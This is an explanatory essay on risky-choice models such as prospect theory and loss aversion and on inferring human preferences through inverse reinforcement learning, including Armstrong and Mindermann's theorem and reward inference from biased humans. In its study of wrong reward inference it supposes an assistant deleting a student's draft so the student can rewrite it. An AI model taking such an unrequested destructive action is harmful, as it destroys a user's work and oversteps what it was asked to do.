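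Passing the first test is weak evidence that a model will pass the other two, because a model can predict held-out answers well by fitting a quirk of the method. Suppose people who aren't sure what a gamble is worth choose prices too close to the middle of the list they are shown. They will overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and a probability weighting parameter will fit that pattern. It will also predict the held-out answers, which came from the same kind of list. But its predictions could be wrong if the experimenter replaced the list with a straight choice.

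### The same person in another task

Loss aversion makes a fairly clear prediction about a new task. If giving up a mug counts as a loss, an owner with $\lambda = 2$ should ask about twice as much for it as they would have paid to get it, provided they don't count money spent as a loss. People tend to ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, a pattern called the endowment effect. If loss aversion explains both this gap and the refusal of coin tosses, the people with the largest gaps should also turn down the most coin tosses.

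Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann, in *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, found a strong positive correlation between measures of loss aversion in the two kinds of choice. They asked 660 customers of a car manufacturer for buying and selling prices for a model car, and offered some of them coin tosses that won €6 or lost between €2 and €7. But a handful of coin tosses can't separate the loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ from a general reluctance to gamble, as Walasek and Stewart's simulations showed for much longer versions of the task. Someone who is cautious but not loss averse might refuse the tosses, offer little as a buyer and hold out for a lot as a seller.

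Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) got a very different result in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*. They asked a representative sample of 3,000 American adults to price a lottery ticket, with real money at stake. The gap between a person's buying and selling prices was unrelated to their measured loss aversion. The correlation between the two prices was slightly negative across the whole sample, and about 0.15 to 0.2 in published experiments with students. The two studies used different goods and different people, so one doesn't refute the other, but a loss-aversion parameter that predicts selling prices for model cars and not for lottery tickets is less general than its name suggests.

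Attitudes to risk are no more stable. Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 people six tasks meant to measure willingness to take risks. People's scores didn't agree across tasks in absolute terms or in rank order, and neither did the parameters of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) fitted to each task. This was partly because people used different strategies in different tasks.

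In a later study, *Econographics*, Chapman and colleagues measured 21 behaviours in about 1,000 Americans, including attitudes to risk, patience, generosity and overconfidence. They used principal components analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that reproduce most of the variation in a longer list, and found that six scores were enough. A model with a separate term for each behaviour would therefore count some things several times, but a single underlying trait would not be enough. Some of the clusters also didn't match the groupings that existing theories predict.

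The standard reply to all these weak correlations is that noise causes them. If two measures have true correlation $\rho$, and each correlates with a repeat of itself at $R_1$ and $R_2$, then the correlation an experimenter should expect to see is

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Two measures as noisy as Tversky and Kahneman's certainty equivalents ($R = 0.55$) would correlate at only 0.55 even if they measured the same trait. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) measured the same thing twice and used the second measurement to correct for noise in the first. This correction changed the conclusions of several well-known experiments.

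Noise can't explain every low correlation, though. If buying and selling prices each have a reliability of 0.55, an observed correlation of 0.2 between them implies a true correlation of about 0.36, which is still modest. Chapman and colleagues also found that each price was fairly stable over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both are noisy measures of one preference.

### New people and new gambles

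Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a way to measure how well a model fitted to one set of data predicts another. They collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers; 30 of the groups came from a single study that compared countries. For every pair of groups, they fitted each model to one group and used it to predict the other's answers.

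Raw errors are hard to compare, since some groups are harder to predict than others. The researchers therefore divided each error by the best that any of their methods could do when fitted directly to the new group:

$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{\text{error on the new group, with parameters fitted elsewhere}}{\text{smallest error of any method fitted to the new group}}.$$

A value of 1 means that fitting elsewhere added no error, and 2 means that it doubled the error. A related measure, transfer deterioration, compares the model only with the same model fitted to the new group. It measures how much a researcher would gain by collecting new data and refitting the model.

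The models compared were expected utility, several versions of CPT and two machine-learning methods that contain no theory of choice. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts gambles into groups using yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities. The other, kernel regression, predicts a gamble's value from the values of similar gambles.

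On held-out answers from the same group, each machine-learning method had a lower error than both expected utility and CPT in 38 of the 44 groups. Full CPT's average error was only 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. Most of CPT's advantage over expected utility came from the curvature of the weighting function. Adding curvature to a model with separate utility exponents for gains and losses cut the ratio to the random forest's error from 1.22 to 1.07, and then adding elevation cut it only to 1.06.

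The ranking changed when the researchers tested the models on a new group. The middle 90% of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for CPT and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two models did equally well at the low end of these ranges, but the random forest did much worse at the high end. Andrews and colleagues also report that the random forest's error was sometimes far higher than CPT's and rarely far lower.

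New gambles hurt the random forest's predictions, but new people were no harder for it than for CPT. In the 30-country study, 29 groups valued the same 27 gambles, and the thirtieth valued 23 of them. When the researchers transferred models only among these groups, the ranges of transfer error for the random forest and CPT were indistinguishable. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the random forest was so flexible that it learned the oddities of one group of people. CPT is also flexible enough to fit most patterns of answers to two-outcome gambles, as its low restrictiveness showed.

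A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose the only observation is that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility fits this with an exponent of about 0.58, and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for everything. If the next group values the same gamble at $4, both methods predict $1 too little. But if the next group faces a 10% chance of $20 and otherwise $10, expected utility predicts about $10.90, close to the $11 that people in the example give. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the gamble's worst outcome of $10.

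The researchers also checked whether they could predict how much worse the random forest would do than CPT without using anyone's answers. They used only facts about the gambles in the two groups, such as the average and spread of the prizes, and cut the squared error in predicting the ratio of the forest's error to CPT's by 70%. The most useful single fact was whether the larger prize varied in the first group. When it didn't, they predicted that the forest's error would be about 5.5 times CPT's, compared with 1.4 times when it did.

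These results don't show that CPT's parameters are the right ones, because expected utility also transferred well and has no probability weighting. Both theories carry over some basic structure, such as the rule that a gamble is worth something between its best and worst prizes, and that may be most of what the random forest lacked. In bad cases, transfer deterioration tended to be worse for models with more parameters. The machine-learning methods narrowed the gap somewhat when the researchers trained them on three groups instead of one.

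### What large data sets add

Training on one small experiment is close to a worst case for machine learning. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that algorithms can now predict bargaining, choice under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models can.

The best-known case in risky choice is a 2021 paper in *Science* by Joshua Peterson and colleagues, *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected choices on roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments, and trained neural networks with different amounts of theory built in. Networks constrained to follow a classic theory did better when data were scarce, but less constrained networks overtook them as the data grew. In the most successful models, how people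 treat payoffs and probabilities depends on the pair of gambles, which no version of CPT with fixed curves can capture.

This doesn't contradict the transfer results. Peterson and colleagues tested their networks on new gambles from the same generator as the old ones, and with thousands of training problems, few of the new gambles were unlike all the old ones. For a random forest trained on only 27 gambles, a new gamble was more likely to be unlike any in the training set.

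In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a learned model of human choice. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. They reported that it also did well in harder tests, which used a new cover story, a changed task structure and a domain missing from the training data.

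Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices for the right reasons. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat back strings of digits far longer than any person can remember. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with misleading ones, such as an order always to give the same letter. A person would have followed the new instructions, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. It may partly have been relying on regularities in the sequence of answers, such as people's habit of repeating themselves. Those regularities would be enough to predict held-out participants' choices, but would be little use in a task where the regularities differ.

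Even if nobody can interpret such a model, its accuracy can prompt researchers to look for a simple explanation that CPT misses.

### Difficulty as a single cause

One possible explanation is that gambles are hard to value. Probability weighting and loss aversion might then both be side effects of that difficulty, and a model with a term for each would have two terms for the same cause.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by comparing lotteries with riskless versions that required the same arithmetic. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it opened all the boxes and paid the average, $22.50 in this example. The screens and instructions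 were almost identical. Nobody has a reason to value a mirror at anything other than its average, whatever they feel about risk.

People still misvalued the mirrors in the familiar way, overvaluing sets with few winning boxes and undervaluing sets with many, with the pattern reversed for losses. The effect was about as strong as for real lotteries. Oprea also measured loss aversion by asking how large a prize people wanted before they would accept an equal chance of losing $10 or $15. They showed apparent loss aversion in the mirrors too, even though only the average counted and they could not lose money at the point where they hesitated. People with stronger anomalies in one version also had stronger ones in the other. The main experiment had 184 participants, and several variations brought the total to 673.

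If that result holds up, much of what $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ measure isn't about probability or loss. But Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and concluded that many participants had misunderstood the task. Three quarters of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly, at their average, and still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

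Uri Simonsohn reported on his blog, Data Colada, that 21% of people in Oprea's experiments gave answers that can't be right under any theory, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In earlier studies the figure was about 3%. Even the participants who made no comprehension errors gave such answers 12% of the time.

Careless answers produce the same pattern as probability weighting. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, near the bottom of a price list that runs to $25, so almost any random answer is too high. If 30% of people answered at random and everyone else said $2.50, the average answer would be $5.50. For a 90% chance, the same mixture of random and accurate answers would average $19.50 instead of $22.50. Carelessness can also explain why the anomalies were correlated across people, since someone who answers carelessly about lotteries will probably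 answer carelessly about mirrors.

Oprea agreed with Simonsohn that noise can look like probability weighting, and that experimenters have paid too little attention to it. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he denied that he had rejected prospect theory or proposed to replace it. He wrote that it has always been a descriptive theory, and that researchers have never quite settled what it describes. In a longer response, he argued that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made and do not undermine his argument that complexity influences how people value lotteries.

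That argument survives, but it is weaker than the article's claim that the anomalies are "in large part systematic mistakes". The quarter of participants the critics cite is evidence against the stronger claim, but it isn't decisive, because people who pass a comprehension test are also likely to be good at averaging boxes, which is all a mirror requires. A lottery has no correct price to work out, so someone could value every mirror correctly and still find the lottery hard to value.

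### A formula for difficulty

Oprea's experiment doesn't say which gambles should be hardest. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a formula that does. They assume ordinary expected utility, with no probability weighting and no loss aversion, and put everything else into the errors:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = G\!\left(\frac{U(x) - U(y)}{d(x, y)}\right).$$

The function $G$ rises from a low probability to a high one and equals one half at zero. The new part, $d$, measures how different the two gambles are. When one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect, the ratio is 1 or −1 and the choice is easiest. When each gamble has large advantages, the ratio is close to zero and people choose almost at random.

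Gamble $y$ pays $20 with a 20% chance and otherwise $3.20, for an average of $6.56. Two other options, a gamble that pays $27 with a 25% chance and otherwise $3, and a sure $9, both average $2.44 more than $y$. With linear utility, $d$ is the average size of the gaps between two options' outcomes when both are ranked from best to worst. The $27 gamble pays $7 more than $y$ in the best 20% of cases, $23.80 more in the next 5%, and 20 cents less in the rest, so $d$ is $2.74. The sure $9 pays $11 less than $y$ in the best 20% of cases and $5.80 more in the rest, so $d$ is $6.84. Dividing $2.44 by $d$ gives ratios of 0.89 for the $27 gamble and 0.36 for the sure $9. With the parameters that Shubatt and Yang estimated, people should pick the $27 gamble over $y$ 79% of the time but the sure $9 over $y$ only 60% of the time. A logit model with linear utility has to predict the same rate for both,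 because the difference in average value is the same.

They fitted the formula to about 10,000 choice problems, with more than a million decisions, from Peterson and colleagues' data and a study by Enke and Shubatt. The table's third column shows what share of the variation in choice rates across problems each model explains.

| Model | Parameters | Variation explained | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
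|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, logit errors | 2 | 54% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, logit errors | 6 | 59% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Comparison difficulty, linear utility | 2 | 65% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Comparison difficulty, curved utility | 3 | 72% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The difficulty model is both more complete and more restrictive than CPT, so on these data there is no trade-off between the two. The benchmark for completeness includes a neural network, which means that three parameters capture 90% of the improvement that a very flexible model can find. (The restrictiveness scores use different random data from the 0.28 that Fudenberg and colleagues reported for CPT, so they aren't comparable with it.)

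There is also direct evidence that the ratio measures difficulty. When people faced the same problem again, they changed their answer about 16% of the time if the ratio was high and almost 30% of the time if it was low. They also took longer to choose and felt less sure when the ratio was low. These effects remained after controlling for the difference in value between the options.

The comparison with CPT is slightly unfair, though, because CPT is a theory of what gambles are worth and needed the logit rule to account for errors. The table shows that a better theory of errors predicts more than extra terms in the value function do. The extra terms might still be useful alongside a better theory of errors, and Shubatt and Yang describe a version of their formula that allows for probability weighting.

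### Choices that separate the two explanations

Difficulty comparing options and distorted preferences often predict the same certainty equivalents. In Shubatt and Yang's model, someone who can't easily rank a gamble among a list of prices gives an answer near the middle of the list. Gambles with a very small or very large chance of winning are easier to compare with money than those in between, which produces the usual probability weighting curve. Asking more people for certainty equivalents therefore won't show which explanation is right.

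Asking the question in reverse will distinguish a stable preference from a pricing error. Suppose someone values a 10% chance of $18 at $3.35, as linear utility and probability weighting with Tversky and Kahneman's median $\gamma$ of 0.61 predict. We then ask what chance of $18 they would find as good as $3.35 for sure. If the weighting is a stable preference, they must answer 10%. But if they care only about average payoffs and overvalued the gamble because it was hard to price, the accurate answer is 18.6%, and difficulty should push their answer higher, towards the middle of a list of probabilities.

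Shubatt and Yang ran this test with 302 people, who gave either certainty equivalents or probability equivalents. The probability equivalents reversed the usual weighting curve, so people seemed to underweight small chances and overweight large ones. With delayed payments, the usual steep discounting of short delays disappeared when people named a delay instead of an amount. A model with a fixed $\gamma$ or a fixed discount function would have passed cross-validation within either set of answers but failed to predict the other.

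They found a similar reversal with pairs of gambles. In one pair, both average about $4.47:

- A 19% chance of $23.50.
- A 94% chance of $4.75.

Most of the 151 participants chose the safer gamble in pairs like this, but the median certainty equivalent was $1.50 higher for the risky one. When people instead named the chance of winning $24 that they considered as good as each gamble, the safer gamble came out ahead by 28 percentage points. People also felt less sure about pricing risky gambles in money and safe ones in probabilities, as the difficulty account implies.

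A preference can still explain the flip if it depends on the question. Other researchers have proposed that people take the gamble in front of them as their reference point and feel a loss whenever they get less than it might have paid. Carelessness would also pull answers towards the middle of both lists. But pure carelessness should affect every gamble equally, whereas people reported the least doubt about gambles close to certainty or impossibility, where the difficulty model predicts the smallest distortion.

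Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problems, however, contradict the difficulty model. Under that model, people choosing directly between two gambles are inconsistent but never biased, so most people should always choose the better one. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility and $d$ by four, so the same share of people should choose the 3,000 over the 4,000 in both problems. Instead, the share fell from 80% to 35%. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their basic model rules out Allais's paradox for the same reason.

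The preference for long shots is less certain. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a sure 5. If people have linear or concave utility, neither difficulty nor random answers can explain this. But in a recent experiment by George Wu, which Simonsohn describes, only about half the participants chose a 10% chance of a prize over a sure amount equal to the gamble's expected value. They were still more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, and showed no such difference when they chose between riskless mirrors and sure amounts. Some distortion of probabilities therefore seems to remain when nobody has to name a price, but a $\gamma$ fitted to certainty equivalents probably overstates it.

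## Inferring a reward together with a model of human error

A wrong explanation can be good enough for predicting choices. A researcher can predict that someone will value a 10% chance of $18 at $3.35 without knowing whether they like long shots or found the gamble hard to price. But the explanation matters for software that buys things on the person's behalf. If they like long shots, the software should pay up to $3.35, but if they misjudged the price, it should pay no more than about $1.80, the average payoff.

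### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each action in each situation. The ordinary method searches for behaviour that earns a high total score under a given reward function, while the inverse method searches for a reward function that would account for given behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

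Given the reward a person is pursuing, software can look for better ways to get it. If it only copies the person's behaviour, it can't do better than the person and may fail when circumstances change.

Most methods assume that people choose better actions more often, by a version of the logit rule that covers any number of options:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\mu Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\mu Q(s,a')}}.$$

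Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward, immediate and later, that the person can expect from taking that action in that situation. AI researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality.

The rule allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. With two options and $\mu = 1$, the estimated difference in reward is the log-odds of the choice. If someone picks the worse option 30% of the time, the better option's estimated reward is higher by 0.85, so the ranking is right. If they pick the worse option 60% of the time, its estimated reward is higher by 0.41, so the mistake is treated as a preference.

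*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A noisily rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model with the wrong bias may be worse. If it assumes that the student overweights immediate rewards, the inferred reward may imply that they enjoy writing through the night, and an assistant acting on it might delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

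An obvious repair is to add an error term $b$:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \mu\,[R(A) - R(B)] + b.$$

But this method can also mistake a real preference for a bias. If someone picks A 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2. With $\mu = 1$, they might prefer A by 2 and have no bias, or prefer B by 1 and have a bias of 3 towards A. As with the ratio $d/a$ in the gambles, the choices determine only the sum of preference and bias. A researcher who can't believe that anyone would want A can always make the bias $b$ large enough to explain the choices away. They would then conclude that someone who buys lottery tickets for the thrill is bad at probability.

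### Why better prediction doesn't help

Paul Christiano argued in a 2015 essay, *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, that the main difficulty in inferring what someone wants is modelling human mistakes. He imagined unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he thought hardly anyone had made progress on the general case.

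Even a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets software imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the software also needs a model of their mistakes, which specifies the parts of their behaviour to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought", Christiano wrote, "it's the main affair." He didn't expect such a model to be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

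### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ (here not a probability), which contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The planner turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, which lists what the person would do in every situation:

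$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Like Christiano, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer must split it into a planner and a reward.

Any reward function will do. For any $R$, we can define a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, and this planner combined with $R$ fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose someone can choose between fruit and cake twice a day, and always takes fruit at breakfast and cake in the evening. All of these descriptions fit:

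| Planner | Reward | Best breakfast | Best evening snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes in the evening | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Fruit | Fruit |
| Makes mistakes at breakfast | Fruit 0, cake 1 | Cake | Cake |
| Always maximises the reward | 1 for what the person takes, 0 for the other food | Fruit | Cake |
| Always minimises the reward | −1 for what the person takes, 0 for the other food | Cake | Fruit |
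| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Either | Either |

The first four descriptions make the same predictions, but each recommends a different one of the four possible menus. The choice of description doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how much cake to stock, but an assistant that serves whatever has the highest inferred reward could get both meals wrong.

The third and fourth rows illustrate a general trick. For any planner $p$, there is an opposite planner $-p$ that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. A perfect maximiser of $R$ therefore behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of $-R$.

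Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They show in three steps that it doesn't help:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can produce the policy, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
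2. The last three rows of the table need little more than the policy. A program can maximise a reward of 1 for whatever the policy recommends, minimise the negative of that reward, or follow the policy and ignore the reward. These strange descriptions are therefore about as simple as any that fit.
3. Turning any pair $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes only two minus signs. Even if simplicity somehow led to the right description, it couldn't distinguish it from one with the opposite reward.

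Whether a program is short depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true pair the shortest. The theorem therefore applies only to reasonable languages, in which these few operations can be written as short programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair of reward and error model most people would consider sensible is more complex than the strange pairs. They point out that the sensible pair would have to specify the exact strength of every bias, and that people don't agree on what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's problems in 1974, the people disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

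The conjecture could be wrong, because the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour may be to list their goals and a few common mistakes. But then the program for the policy would contain that list, and the strange pairs could use the same program. They would be as simple as the sensible pair, though no simpler, so simplicity still wouldn't identify the right one.

Not knowing the reward can lead to large losses. In a single choice between two options with rewards between −1 and 1, the wrong option can earn 2 less than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum if any reward is possible.

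### What could break the tie

The theorem shows that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour and simplicity alone. Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

Such assumptions would settle the case of fruit and cake. If the person's tastes don't depend on the time of day and they care which food they get, only the first two rows remain. If people also make more mistakes when they are tired at the end of the day, we can choose the first row. We could ask the person instead, but their answer is also behaviour that we have to interpret. To use it, we would have to assume that they are more honest or clear-headed when they answer than when they choose the cake.

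Data on how an agent reaches its decisions can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read its code to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

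### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people plan, with as few assumptions as possible. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. One planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. They represented the planner with a neural network and inferred the rewards by adjusting them until the network reproduced the demonstrator's actions.

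To get around the impossibility result, they assumed either that they knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. In the second case, they started the network from that assumption. They then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward.

| How the researchers set the planner | Reward earned, average | Reward earned, perfect demonstrator | Actions predicted, perfect demonstrator |
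|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed as optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Fixed as noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted actions best but was almost useless for finding out what the demonstrator wanted. Its share of the maximum reward was 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to the true ones. The researchers tested the predictions on new grids with the walls moved, so neither cross-validation nor a mild test of transfer would have caught the problem.

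Shah and colleagues' results are more favourable to learning biases than their conclusion is. They conclude that the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss in performance from using an approximate neural network instead of an exact planner. An exact planner earned 98.1% when the demonstrator was perfect, and it beat the network trained on known rewards for all six demonstrators without noise. But it did worse than that network for five of the six noisy demonstrators, and it averaged only 71.9%.

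If we know someone's bias, their wishes can be easier to infer than those of a rational person. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell from their behaviour which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

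No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour. The divergence is zero if the model gives every action the same probability as the person does, and it grows as the model gives less probability to the actions the person takes.

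Hong and colleagues first show that if actions can vary continuously, then for any data set and any assumed model there is a true model, as close to the assumed one as we like, for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They construct this true model by giving the person a huge but very narrow spike of extra probability at exactly the recorded actions, but only if the reward has some extreme value. The spikes hardly change the person's overall behaviour, but they make the extreme reward by far the best explanation of the data. Nobody's behaviour has spikes like this, and Hong and colleagues regard the case as unlikely in practice.

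Their second result excludes such spikes by requiring the log-probability of each action to be a smooth, strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$. In that case,

$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{divergence},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the function curves. If the human model improves, the limit on the reward error falls in proportion.

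This limit can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues calculate how large the divergence can get if the person is more short-sighted than the model assumes. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.90 instead of an assumed 0.95, their formula allows a divergence of up to 100. If the model simply guessed at random among the five actions, the divergence would never exceed about 1.6.

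The experiments are better evidence. In simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred reward tended to be more accurate when the human model was more accurate. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and built a policy that imitated them. The players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred reward steadily improved.

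But the unknown reward in Lunar Lander was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The possible rewards didn't include wanting to miss the pad, so the minimiser in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem couldn't arise. Hong and colleagues say they set aside the question of whether behaviour determines the reward. Their divergence also compares the person's behaviour with the model's prediction given the person's true reward, which an observer doesn't know. If the person with the cake really wants fruit all day, a model of a perfect maximiser gets their evenings completely wrong when given that reward, but fits their behaviour perfectly when given a different one.

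A wrong human model also gives no warning that it is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward implied by such a model is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. Joar Skalse, Alessandro Abate and others have studied which rewards remain possible once the behaviour is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question to an agent's beliefs about the world, since its next action depends on what it believes as well as what it wants.

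### The case for approximate rationality

In practice, assuming that people are roughly rational has worked quite well. Christiano accepted that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubted that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. Shah and colleagues' results also support the assumption as a starting point, since beginning with a near-optimal planner raised the average reward from 2.6% to 86.4%. In the terms of the theorem, "people are usually trying to get what they want" is a very useful normative assumption.

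Researchers can also make the model of human error more realistic while still limiting what the planner can do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who search a little, act, and then plan again. With this model, researchers can infer a person's goal even from a plan that failed.

The two-option calculation shows roughly when the simple assumption fails. If people choose the better option more than half the time, the logit rule ranks the two correctly. It may still get the size of the difference wrong, which matters when one option is risky or the reward has to be traded off against another. If most people mistakenly choose the worse option, the rule gets the ranking wrong too.

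### Bias that behaviour can't reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most work on inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's behaviour as fixed. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who are still learning which of several options succeeds most often. In this setting, an AI system sees which options a user picks but not whether those options succeed.

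Some users misperceive the results. They register a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$, so an option that really succeeds with probability $m$ seems to succeed with probability

$$u\,m + v\,(1 - m).$$

Suppose that two options succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and a very confused user has $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.7$. To this user, the options seem to succeed 40% and 50% of the time, so the user will tend to settle on the worse one. A user with perfect perception would behave the same way if the options actually succeeded 40% and 50% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' sequences of choices have identical probabilities, however many choices the system observes. In simulations with 10,000 users of each type and up to 800 choices per user, several classifiers distinguished biased from unbiased users with only 50% accuracy.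 The system should recommend the option the user settled on if the user is unbiased, but the other option if the user is this confused.

An observer who also saw the real results could tell the users apart, so this problem is easier to solve than Armstrong and Mindermann's. The problem also needn't change the recommendation. A user who notices every success but mistakes half the failures for successes would think the options succeed 80% and 70% of the time, and would still rank them correctly.

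Biechy and colleagues also examine confirmation bias, in which users discount failures of an option they already believe in. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 choices. The system can expose the bias by making an option fail on purpose. An unbiased user soon gives the option up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. When the system forced users to keep picking the option, it took 16 rounds to correctly classify about 95% of an evenly mixed group, compared with 27 rounds when the system waited for users to pick it. But if a user has a fixed bias and never mistakes a failure for a success ($v = 0$), forced failures reveal nothing.

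All the users in these experiments were simulated. Biechy and colleagues admit that 16 failures in a row would drive real people away, and say nobody should be allowed to fabricate results outside the simulation.

### Asking another model what counts as a mistake

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to supply the missing assumption. They fit a reward model to comparisons between two answers to a question, one correct and one that reflects a known bias. A typical example is the Linda problem, in which many people think that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. To simulate biased people, they label the biased answer as preferred in three-quarters of the comparisons.

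With a fixed sensitivity $\mu$, the logit rule has to learn the bias. It estimates a reward for the biased answer that is higher by $\ln 3/\mu$, so changing $\mu$ changes the size of the gap but not its direction. Horter and colleagues instead asked a language model how likely each choice was to be biased, and gave a lower $\mu$ to the choices it rated more likely to be biased. If $\mu$ is 0.1 for the three biased choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward, because 0.9 is more than three times 0.1.

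They then trained a language model to earn the resulting rewards. It chose the correct answer on 67.6% of about 2,900 test questions, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.8% when they used a fixed sensitivity.

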